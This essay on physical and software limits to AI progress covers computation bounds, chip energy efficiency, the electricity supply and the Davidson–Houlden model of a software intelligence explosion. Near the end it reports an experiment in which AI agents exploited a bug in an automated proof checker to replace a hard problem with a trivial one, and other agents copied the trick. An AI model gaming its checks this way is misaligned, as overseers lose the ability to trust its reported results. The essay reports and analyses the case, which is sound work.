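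Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, also objects that Bremermann ignored the processor's size. Suppose a processor does one thing at a time, and each step involves the whole device. A step then takes at least h/(mc^2), which is shorter for a heavier processor, and at least as long as light needs to cross the device, which is shorter for a smaller one. But a processor smaller than about Gm/c^2 would collapse into a black hole. The shortest possible step is therefore √(hG/c^5), or about 10^-43 seconds, which is roughly the Planck time. This limits a serial processor to about 10^43 steps per second, whatever its mass.

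This limit is consistent with Lloyd's higher total if his laptop has at least tens of millions of parts working at once. It is only a rough minimum for the length of a step, and it rests on the same untested reasoning about gravity as the Planck length. Present processors run at a few billion cycles per second, about 33 orders of magnitude below the limit, so it doesn't affect them.

### One mind or many

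The speed of light, one of the best-tested limits in physics, constrains computers far sooner. Light travels only ten centimetres in one cycle of a processor running at three billion cycles per second. The table shows how long a signal moving at the speed of light takes to cross machines of different sizes. Signals in real wires and fibres are slower.

| Width of machine | Time for light to cross | Cycles of a 3 GHz chip in that time |
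|---|---|---|
| 3 centimetres (a chip) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
| 100 metres (a data centre) | 0.33 microseconds | 1,000 |
| 12,742 kilometres (the Earth) | 42 milliseconds | 130 million |
| 150 million kilometres (Earth to Sun) | 8.3 minutes | 1.5 trillion |

Lloyd measures how parallel a computer has to be with the same kind of ratio, the time light takes to cross the computer divided by the time for one operation. The ratio is about 10 billion for his laptop, so light crosses only a tiny fraction of the laptop while a bit flips. For a black hole it is below one, so every bit can influence every other within about one operation.

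A larger computer is therefore less unified. Suppose a machine as wide as the Earth needed information from all its parts before each decision. A signal would take 85 milliseconds to cross the machine and return, so it could make fewer than 12 decisions a second. That is roughly the pace of a quick person, though each decision could draw on far more computation than a person's. During each round trip, every region would run through hundreds of millions of cycles using only local information. Regions could reach different conclusions before signals passed between them, so the machine would be more like an organisation than a single mind.

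Adding parts lengthens the delay, but slowly. Jordan notes that at a fixed density, the average distance between parts grows with the cube root of their number, so messages take ten times as long when there are a thousand times as many parts.

How much the delay set by the speed of light matters depends on the task. Distant machines can easily divide a search through many independent possibilities, but not a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. The roughly 10,000 AI agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof worked as many cooperating programs. A compact machine could also be very capable, since a signal could cross a 100-metre building and return 1.5 million times a second. The speed of light therefore limits the size of a fast, unified mind, but gives no reason to think that such a mind must fall short of superintelligence.

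### The whole observable universe

Lloyd later applied the same rules to everything that light has had time to reach us from since the Big Bang. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, starts with a region about ct across, where t is the universe's age. Its average density is close to the critical density, about 1/(Gt^2), at which expansion only just escapes the pull of gravity. This gives an energy of about c^5t/G. Dividing by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total so far:

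c^5t^2/(Għ) = (t/t_P)^2

where t_P is the Planck time. Lloyd ignored small factors such as 2π and put the total at about 10^120 operations. *The Observer World* (2026) gives about 10^121. Lloyd's estimate for memory is 10^90 bits in matter and radiation, or 10^120 if gravity can also store information up to the holographic bound, which nobody has confirmed.

Davies gets a slightly higher memory limit, 10^122 bits, and stresses that it changes with time. As the universe ages, light arrives from further away, and the limit grows as the square of the universe's age. Dark energy, which speeds up the expansion, creates a horizon, and no signal from beyond it can ever reach us. If the density of dark energy stays constant, a memory limit based on that horizon levels off not far above its present value.

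In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate how many bits a civilisation could process in all future time. They imagine one that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The expansion of space weakens the beams and carries distant matter out of reach, so the civilisation collects only about a sixty-fourth of the energy within its cosmic horizon. The horizon also gives space a tiny minimum temperature, so processing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the collected energy by this minimum gives a total of at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

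That result assumes constant dark energy. If dark energy grew stronger, the limit would be much lower. If it faded enough for the acceleration to end, there would be no permanent horizon and the argument would fail. Reversible computing, which doesn't erase bits, might also avoid the limit. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes this as a promising way for a civilisation to last forever, but reports Krauss and Starkman's reply that sophisticated information processing would have to erase some bits.

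Computing power that kept doubling would reach even these limits within centuries. Krauss and Starkman calculate that Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years or so, could not continue for more than 600 years anywhere in the universe. Lloyd found that, at the Moore's law rate, computers would advance from a laptop of the year 2000 to the limit for a one-kilogram machine in about 250 years, though he thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

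## How far are today's chips and power supplies from their limits?

Heat limits computers long before Lloyd's cap on speed does. Erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat, and by one estimate the AI chips of 2025 were about 6.5 orders of magnitude above that minimum. Chips that use today's kind of transistor can probably become only a hundred or so times more efficient. The supply of chips and electricity is a much nearer constraint. If AI's demand for power keeps doubling every year, it will reach a tenth of the world's electricity in about 2029.

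### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must release to erase one bit at a given temperature. Erasing means resetting the bit to 0, whatever its value was before. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. After the reset it has one possible state and no entropy. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which must therefore be at least k ln 2. This gives

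Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Cooling a chip lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but on Earth it doesn't reduce the total energy needed. At 3 kelvin, the minimum is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. But that energy becomes heat, and even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 3 kelvin to room temperature, so the total is the same as for a chip at room temperature.

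Physicists took half a century to test Landauer's limit. In 2012 a team from Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern used a laser to trap a microscopic glass bead that could sit in either of two positions, standing for 0 and 1. They erased the bit by forcing the bead into one position and measured the heat released, which came closer to the limit the more slowly they moved the bead. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues measured 4.2 × 10^-21 joules for erasing a bit stored in a tiny magnet at 300 kelvin, 44 percent above the limit. Most physicists accept the limit, though a few philosophers of physics consider the usual derivations circular.

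Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that erasing a bit in a time τ takes more work than the Landauer limit, and that the extra work is proportional to 1/τ. A processor running at billions of cycles per second therefore can't quite reach the limit.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can in principle compute without erasing any. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so information is lost. A controlled-NOT gate has two inputs and two outputs. It passes the first bit through unchanged and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it erases nothing, and Landauer's limit sets no minimum on the heat it must produce.

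A long calculation with gates like this fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use up the energy the gates had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to avoid erasing them. The computer works out the answer, copies it into blank memory and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the workspace to its starting state. This takes about twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory.

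Real circuits also lose energy to electrical resistance. Reversible designs reduce the loss by charging wires gradually and recycling the charge, so a circuit that runs ten times more slowly loses roughly a tenth as much energy per step. Doing the same work per second then takes ten times as many chips. That isn't worthwhile at the moment, because energy costs AI companies little compared with hardware, as Ostrovsky notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Reversible hardware is still at the test-chip stage. The start-up Vaire Computing built a test chip in 2025 that recovers part of the energy in its circuits, but none of the leading AI chips works this way.

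### From erased bits to arithmetic

Comparing AI chips with Landauer's limit requires an estimate of how many bits each FLOP erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) bases a rough estimate on multiplying two 8-bit numbers, which erases 8 of the 16 input bits if the result is also an 8-bit number. Forethought adds a little for the intermediate steps and rounds to 10. At Landauer's limit of 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, that allows 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so they were about 3 million times (6.5 orders of magnitude) less efficient than the limit allows.

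The newest chips still perform near 10^13 FLOP per joule. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which went into full production in 2026. Dividing the site's peak speed by its power gives 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 8-bit numbers, twice that with 4-bit numbers, and 1.6 × 10^12 with 16-bit numbers. Arithmetic with fewer bits uses less energy but is less precise, and AI models work surprisingly well despite the lost precision.

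The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, chips would improve by 6.5 OOMs and reach the limit in about 44 years. DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* gives a doubling time for computers in general of 1.6 years up to 2000 and about 2.6 years afterwards. At those rates, the limit would be 35 or 56 years away, respectively.

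The weakest step in this estimate is the 10 erasures per FLOP. That figure covers mainly an operation's inputs and outputs, but ordinary logic gates also erase bits at the steps in between. A reader commenting on the forum post *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* asked whether a FLOP could take a million erasures, which the reader thought excessive. If it did, the gap would be only about 1.5 OOMs. Epoch AI's model of chips has a more plausible range of 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per 4-bit FLOP. If each switch erased one bit, the upper figure would give a ceiling of about 10^17 FLOP per joule. That is four OOMs above the chips of 2025, or about 27 years of progress at 40 percent a year. So Forethought's 6.5 OOMs requires a chip whose internal operations are already close to reversible.

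### How much is left in silicon

That model of chips comes from *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all present processors. The model adds up two amounts of energy for each FLOP. The first is the energy to switch one transistor, multiplied by the number of switches. Ho and colleagues estimate that the lowest achievable energy per switch is between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, which is 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit. A switch needs some margin like this because random thermal motion would otherwise keep flipping it.

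The second use of energy is sending signals along wires. Each signal charges a wire and then discharges it, which uses CV^2 of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Longer wires have more capacitance, so they use more energy. At the most pessimistic end of every range, wires alone would limit 4-bit chips to 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule.

Ho and colleagues drew thousands of combinations from these ranges. The typical result was about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, or 2.9 × 10^14 at 16-bit if energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. The 16-bit figure is about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip when they wrote. The plausible range is 50 to 1,000 times.

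Chips have since used up some of that room. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives the power draw of a Rubin chip as roughly 1.8 kilowatts, which implies 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision. That leaves room for about a 130-fold improvement, enough for 14 years at 40 percent a year. With 4-bit numbers, the chip reaches 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which is already past the pessimistic limit for wires, and has room for about a 250-fold improvement. These limits are for arithmetic, though, and don't cover fetching data from a separate memory chip. The wires in the model average at most 190 nanometres, and data from memory has to travel thousands of times further.

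If energy were the only limit, training runs could still be far bigger than today's. Ho and colleagues imagine a year-long run that uses as much energy as the world consumed in 2021. With the best 16-bit chips their model allows, it could perform about 10^35 FLOP. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 FLOP, a billion times less.

### The brain's electricity bill

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Forethought estimates that a person's learning over a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 5 × 10^13 per joule. On that estimate, the brain is five times as efficient as a Rubin chip doing 8-bit arithmetic. But nobody knows how to count a brain's FLOP properly, and estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, so the brain could be far more efficient than today's chips, or less efficient.

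| System or limit | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (16-bit) | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Data centre of Rubin chips (8-bit) | 7 × 10^12 |
| Human brain (very uncertain) | 5 × 10^13 |
| Best for CMOS, 16-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Best for CMOS, 4-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 5 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's limit, 3,000 erasures per FLOP | 10^17 |
| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per FLOP (Forethought) | 3 × 10^19 |

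The total energy needed for learning is easier to compare, and the brain needs far less. In 30 years it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an average American household for six months. Ostrovsky reports that training the final version of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Most of this difference comes from the amount of computation used for learning, not from the energy used per FLOP.

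The human brain achieves human-level intelligence on 20 watts, so no law about energy can rule out a machine that does the same. But we can't infer from the brain the most intelligence that energy limits would allow. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains.

### Room for more chips

AI can also grow by running more chips. Forethought estimates how far this could go from the energy available, assuming that chip production could expand as far as the power supply. It estimates that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent. It also assumes that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together these give a 300,000-fold increase, which Forethought counts as about five OOMs. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add another factor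 of a billion, or nine OOMs.

The assumptions are increasingly optimistic. If the 3,000-fold increase starts from the world's total energy use, it means capturing more than a quarter of all the sunlight that strikes the planet. The last nine orders of magnitude would take a swarm of collectors surrounding the Sun, and signals between its parts would take minutes even at the speed of light. Forethought deliberately leaves out regulation, cost and other human constraints, so its figures show how much room there is for growth but not how quickly anyone could use it.

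AI has already used up part of the first factor. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly New York State's peak demand. To get this figure, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by each chip's maximum power draw, then by 2.5 to cover networking, cooling and other equipment. If these data centres ran constantly at full power, they would use just under 1 percent of the world's electricity.

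Data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling each year. If AI's 30 gigawatts kept doubling at that rate, it would reach 10 percent of the world's present electricity supply in mid-2029 and 30 percent in early 2031. After that, AI could add computing power only as fast as the world built power stations and chips became more efficient. Efficiency gains of 40 percent a year would take about seven years to increase computing power tenfold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is tenfold every two and a half years. The electricity supply could therefore slow the growth of AI's hardware by more than half within about five years, but it wouldn't stop AI.

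Official projections are lower. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an International Energy Agency forecast of 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is 3 percent of world electricity and an average of 108 gigawatts. Ostrovsky calculates that on current trends, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by then, close to the average of 120 gigawatts that all American industry used in 2025.

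### What is in short supply

Electricity is already scarce where AI companies want it. According to Hsiao's *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), NVIDIA promotes its new system on output per megawatt, treating power as scarce and silicon as plentiful. Often the difficulty is connecting to the grid. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI's Energy Bill Is Coming Due*, citing the research firm Sightline Climate, reports that companies had announced 11 gigawatts of data centres on which construction had not begun because the grid was not ready.

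Companies can work around this. Ostrovsky describes how xAI used on-site gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, although levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Data centres could also partly shut down when demand peaks. Cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 percent this way could free 76 gigawatts of American capacity, if operators solved the technical problems. Epoch AI argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and Ostrovsky expects supply to keep up because a company that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power.

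A single site may be harder to expand. The largest American power station generates about 7 gigawatts, and training a frontier model could take 10 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI has outlined a training run of that size split among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Training can tolerate the communication delay between sites better than a single mind split between them could.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, ahead of the processors themselves. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor, and factories need special equipment to join the two in one package. New factories can relieve such shortages, but only slowly.

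### Will memory stop progress first?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who developed widely used methods for running models at low precision, expects hardware to stop AI much sooner than any physical limit would. Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who forecast superintelligence treat computation as abstract and forget that information has to travel.

A processor can only work on data that has reached it. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. Processors keep small stores of data called caches. Larger caches are slower, even with the same technology, because they are further from the part that does the arithmetic. Memory therefore takes up almost all of a modern chip. Dettmers says designers could easily build a chip capable of 10 billion billion operations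 per second, but could never supply it with data fast enough for it to be useful.

Dettmers also argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. AI escaped this for years because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, were improving exponentially. He thinks that their performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, designers have relied on features they can add only once, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, and the steps down from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Going below 4 bits would mean trading memory against speed. That leaves improvements to whole racks of chips, which he expected to run out in 2026 or 2027. He therefore predicted "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

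Dettmers argues that superintelligence would not help, because current chips and the transformer, the design behind most language models, are already close to physically optimal and leave little to improve. He compares this with the human brain, which he thinks cannot grow because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a larger one.

Dettmers's comparison with the human brain weakens his case. A limit on what a mother can eat explains why human brains stopped growing, but that limit doesn't apply to data centres. The estimate by Ho and colleagues, though it covers only arithmetic, puts CMOS two orders of magnitude short of its limit. Dettmers's argument is stronger on rising costs than on physical optimality.

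Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU programs at Together AI, published a reply within days. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that AI developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. State-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent. The models then in use also lagged behind the hardware, because developers had trained them on older chips before the largest new clusters were ready.

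Fu's figures show room for improvement, but raising utilisation from 20 percent to a perfect 100 would only multiply useful computation by five. At recent growth rates, AI companies get that much from new chips in under two years. Low utilisation also results partly from the problem Dettmers describes, since processors sit idle while they wait for data. When Fu and Dettmers debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed that AI agents were already very useful, and Dettmers advised listeners to use them or be left behind.

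### What happened in 2026

GPUs did improve in 2026, though mostly in the ways Dettmers had described. With 16-bit numbers, a Rubin chip does only about 60 percent more work per joule than the H100 did four years earlier. With 8-bit numbers, the gain is about 3.5-fold, partly because NVIDIA designed Rubin around low precision. Going from 16 bits to 8 more than quadruples Rubin's speed, while it only doubled the H100's. Only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1, so this source of progress will run out.

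Counting raw arithmetic understates the gain for the work AI now does. SemiAnalysis explains that agents carry long histories from step to step, which puts a heavy load on memory and on the links between chips, the parts Dettmers expected to limit progress. Artificial Analysis tests these parts by replaying real coding sessions and counting how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for NVIDIA's GB300, the generation before Rubin, and about a twentieth as many for the older H200. Each agent on the GB300 therefore uses about 11 watts, roughly half as much power as a human brain, although the figure depends on which model the agent runs.

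Estimates of how much NVIDIA's Rubin improves on the GB300 vary widely. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own measurement that Rubin handles up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt. SemiAnalysis modelled a much smaller advantage, with Rubin earning 39 percent more revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 setup, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. The typical gain probably lies between the two, since NVIDIA's figure is for the most favourable case and revenue isn't the same as output.

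Epoch AI's figures for the whole industry are better evidence because they don't depend on a test chosen by one company. In the year to late 2026, total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of arithmetic capacity became nearly 1.8 times as useful for running agents, by a measure that includes memory and communication between chips.

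Engineers are also shortening the distance between memory and processor. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes the Groq 3, a chip that has its memory on the same piece of silicon as its processor. It can read about 80 terabytes per second, almost four times as fast as a Rubin chip, but it holds only about 500 megabytes, compared with Rubin's 288 gigabytes. NVIDIA uses the two together, with Rubin processing the long input and Groq 3 generating the answer. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) predicts more such specialisation, because different agent tasks need very different amounts of memory for each FLOP. Dettmers was right that designers would face trade-offs between speed and memory, but so far they have worked around them by combining several kinds of chip.

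His deadline runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to say that he was wrong about scaling, but he was mistaken in claiming that GPUs had stopped improving in any way that matters. His broader claim about AGI (artificial general intelligence) will take longer to settle, because he counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work. But an intelligence explosion could begin without robots, through software and chip design. One of the first jobs in that process is writing fast programs for GPUs, which is Fu's own speciality, and he says that AI agents can already do it with human guidance.

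## How much can software improve, and would progress slow before any ceiling?

Software has a ceiling, because no program could make a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. By one rough estimate, AI's software will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below that ceiling when AI takes over AI research, which is probably enough room to reach superintelligence. But progress could slow long before software reached the ceiling, either because improvements become harder to find or because AI researchers lack the computing power to test their ideas.

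### The gap to human learning

The estimate comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They start from the day when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. They assume the company's computing power stays fixed from then on, so all further progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and everything else except chips.

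Davidson and Houlden treat human learning as a milestone on the way to the ceiling. A lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, by the same estimate Forethought used for the brain. They guess that training the first AI able to automate all AI research will take 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times as much as a recent frontier model. If that AI is only as good as a human expert, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. Both compute figures are uncertain, so they allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

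### Gains beyond the brain

The brain is not the best possible learner either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways software could learn better than it does and guess how much each would multiply learning efficiency.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a system of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
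| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication within teams | 3 to 10 |

Human experts spend at most a third of the day learning their subject, and few of their teachers explain it well. The brain's wiring adds physical constraints. Its signals travel slowly, and each synapse (a connection between neurons) adjusts based only on nearby activity, while AI training can adjust every connection in a network at once. The brain's learning algorithms came from evolution, which searches blindly and often produces poor designs, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. People also have to coordinate through language, whereas copies of an AI could pass their internal states directly to one another.

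The seven factors multiply to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought the top figure extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between AI and human learning gives their total of 6 to 16. At the recent rate of about one OOM of effective compute a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

They admit that much of this is guesswork. It would also be a much larger gain than any seen so far. The largest they found in Epoch AI's records is a hundredfold improvement, over three years, in how efficiently developers could train a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

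### A honeybee that studies for a million years

The largest factor in the table depends on Chinchilla scaling, a rule DeepMind published in 2022 for dividing a fixed amount of computation between making a model bigger and training it on more data. DeepMind found that language models do best with about 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

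If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the rule calls for 2 × 10^15 pieces of data. A person who takes in one piece per second for 30 years gets only about 10^9, roughly two million times fewer. So a much smaller brain trained on much more data could learn just as much with less computation. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated that this would reduce the computation by 4.5 orders of magnitude.

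James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this part of the estimate. In Forethought's November podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and Davidson discuss the estimate's implication that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. A honeybee has about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person.

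Tillman's doubt seems reasonable. DeepMind derived its rule from language models that mostly had more tokens than parameters, while the brain, by this count, has 100,000 synapses for every piece of data. Nobody knows whether the rule holds so far outside the range of the original experiments, or for anything built like a brain. The figure of one piece of data per second is also arbitrary. If eyesight supplies a thousand pieces per second, the brain's shortage of data is a thousand times smaller.

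Dropping this gain lowers the ceiling less than one might expect. The other six factors multiply to 3 to 9 OOMs. Trimming the top figure in the same proportion as before brings the total to about 5 to 12 OOMs, so even the low end allows a 100,000-fold improvement.

### Returns that fall on the way up

Davidson and Houlden model a version of Good's loop that runs on software alone. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1, the same time if r is exactly 1 (exponential growth), and more time if r is below 1.

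To estimate r, they started from Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They then made several adjustments:

- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than simply running extra copies;
- up to 4, to include improvements that developers make after the main training run;
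- down to 3, because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer be growing;
- down to 1.7, because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware;
- down to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

These adjustments are large compared with the difference between 1.2 and 1, so someone with slightly different judgement could easily reach an estimate below 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that r starts above 1.

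Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Under this assumption, even a distant ceiling slows progress from the start, unlike the hard cap in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth.

Suppose the ceiling is 36 doublings away, a factor of about 70 billion, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it falls by about 0.033 with each doubling and reaches 1 after six. Progress then stops accelerating, with software 64 times better than at the start. If r starts at 2.4, it falls twice as fast but takes 21 doublings to reach 1, by which time software is about two million times better. In general, if r starts at r₀, progress accelerates for a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings to the ceiling.

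The model also shows how strong the acceleration would be. Each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3, because researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work and have to share computing power. They also assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would at once make this about eight times faster, or one doubling every 11 days.

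If r starts at 1.2, the doubling time then falls only from 11 days to 10 over about two months before rising. If r starts at 2.4, it falls to two days in about three and a half months. So at the median value of 1.2, nearly all the extra speed comes from automating the researchers, and the feedback loop adds only about 14 percent. Even so, software would double about 23 times in the first year, compared with four times at the recent pace.

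### How much progress in one year?

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing values at random from their ranges. AI made at least three years of progress within one year in about 60 percent of runs, and at least ten years of progress in about 20 percent. They measure progress against the recent pace of AI as a whole and attribute half of that pace to growing computing power, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

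Progress from GPT-2, which often became incoherent within a paragraph, to ChatGPT took three years. Another jump that large, starting from systems that already match top experts at AI research, would probably produce AI much more capable than people in many fields. On these numbers, a slowdown that begins after a few doublings could still come too late to prevent superintelligence.

The authors have little confidence in the exact figures, especially the distance to the ceiling. Their rule for how r falls could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling, or they might hold up until software was within one order of magnitude of it. The model leaves out new chips, which makes its estimates of progress conservative, but it also leaves out pauses for safety testing or for people to understand what the AI has done, which would slow progress.

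The model may also overstate the explosion by assuming that automation arrives all at once, since weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden checked this with a version in which automation builds up over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one year stayed near 60 percent, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 30 percent. But this version starts earlier, with a higher r and a more distant ceiling, so the rise doesn't show that gradual automation makes an explosion bigger.

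### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Sceptics think returns to research are already too low for an explosion, or soon will be. Their best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They estimated that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and found similar declines in output per researcher in many other fields.

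r can be above 1 even when output per researcher falls. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, so r for chips is about 5. If the chips had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated. By Bloom's figures, however, r for the whole American economy is about a third. Whether evidence from other fields suggests that AI progress would accelerate therefore depends heavily on which field AI research resembles.

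Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could make up for falling productivity by adding researchers. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This would work only once, because the next 18-fold increase would need still more chips or better software. Whether better software would arrive soon enough depends on r.

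In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that progress in understanding systems like the brain meets a "complexity brake". It slows because the more scientists learn, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. Both sides expected human-level AI to depend on understanding intelligence. Developers instead trained large networks whose workings they still only partly understand, which avoided much of the difficulty Allen described.

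In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim for which its supporters have offered too little evidence. Besides citing the work on ideas getting harder to find, he points out that a process with several necessary steps can go no faster than its slowest one, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess. His case is a good reason not to assume that r is above 1, but it isn't evidence that r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden already put the probability that r is below 1 at about 40 percent.

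Genewein and colleagues list several other possible bottlenecks, and leave open whether each would halt progress or only slow it. These include money and materials, the limits of neural networks, deliberate regulation, and data shortages, the subject of Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The bottleneck most specific to self-improvement is what they call the evaluation problem. An AI can't select improvements it can't reliably measure, and a fast-moving loop of self-improvement will exploit any flaw in the measure. In one experiment they describe, AI agents were proving mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference when one found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick, although some objected and organised a boycott.

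The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research suffers less from this problem than most fields. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he points to measures that are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, the critic he was answering, thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel's argument is stronger for the early stages of the loop, when the aim is a better learning algorithm, than for later ones, when people would need to check whether a system's judgement exceeds their own.

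### Plenty of researchers, not enough experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, the amount of thinking devoted to research rises 900-fold overnight while the number of chips stays the same. How much the extra thinking helps depends on how well it can replace experiments.

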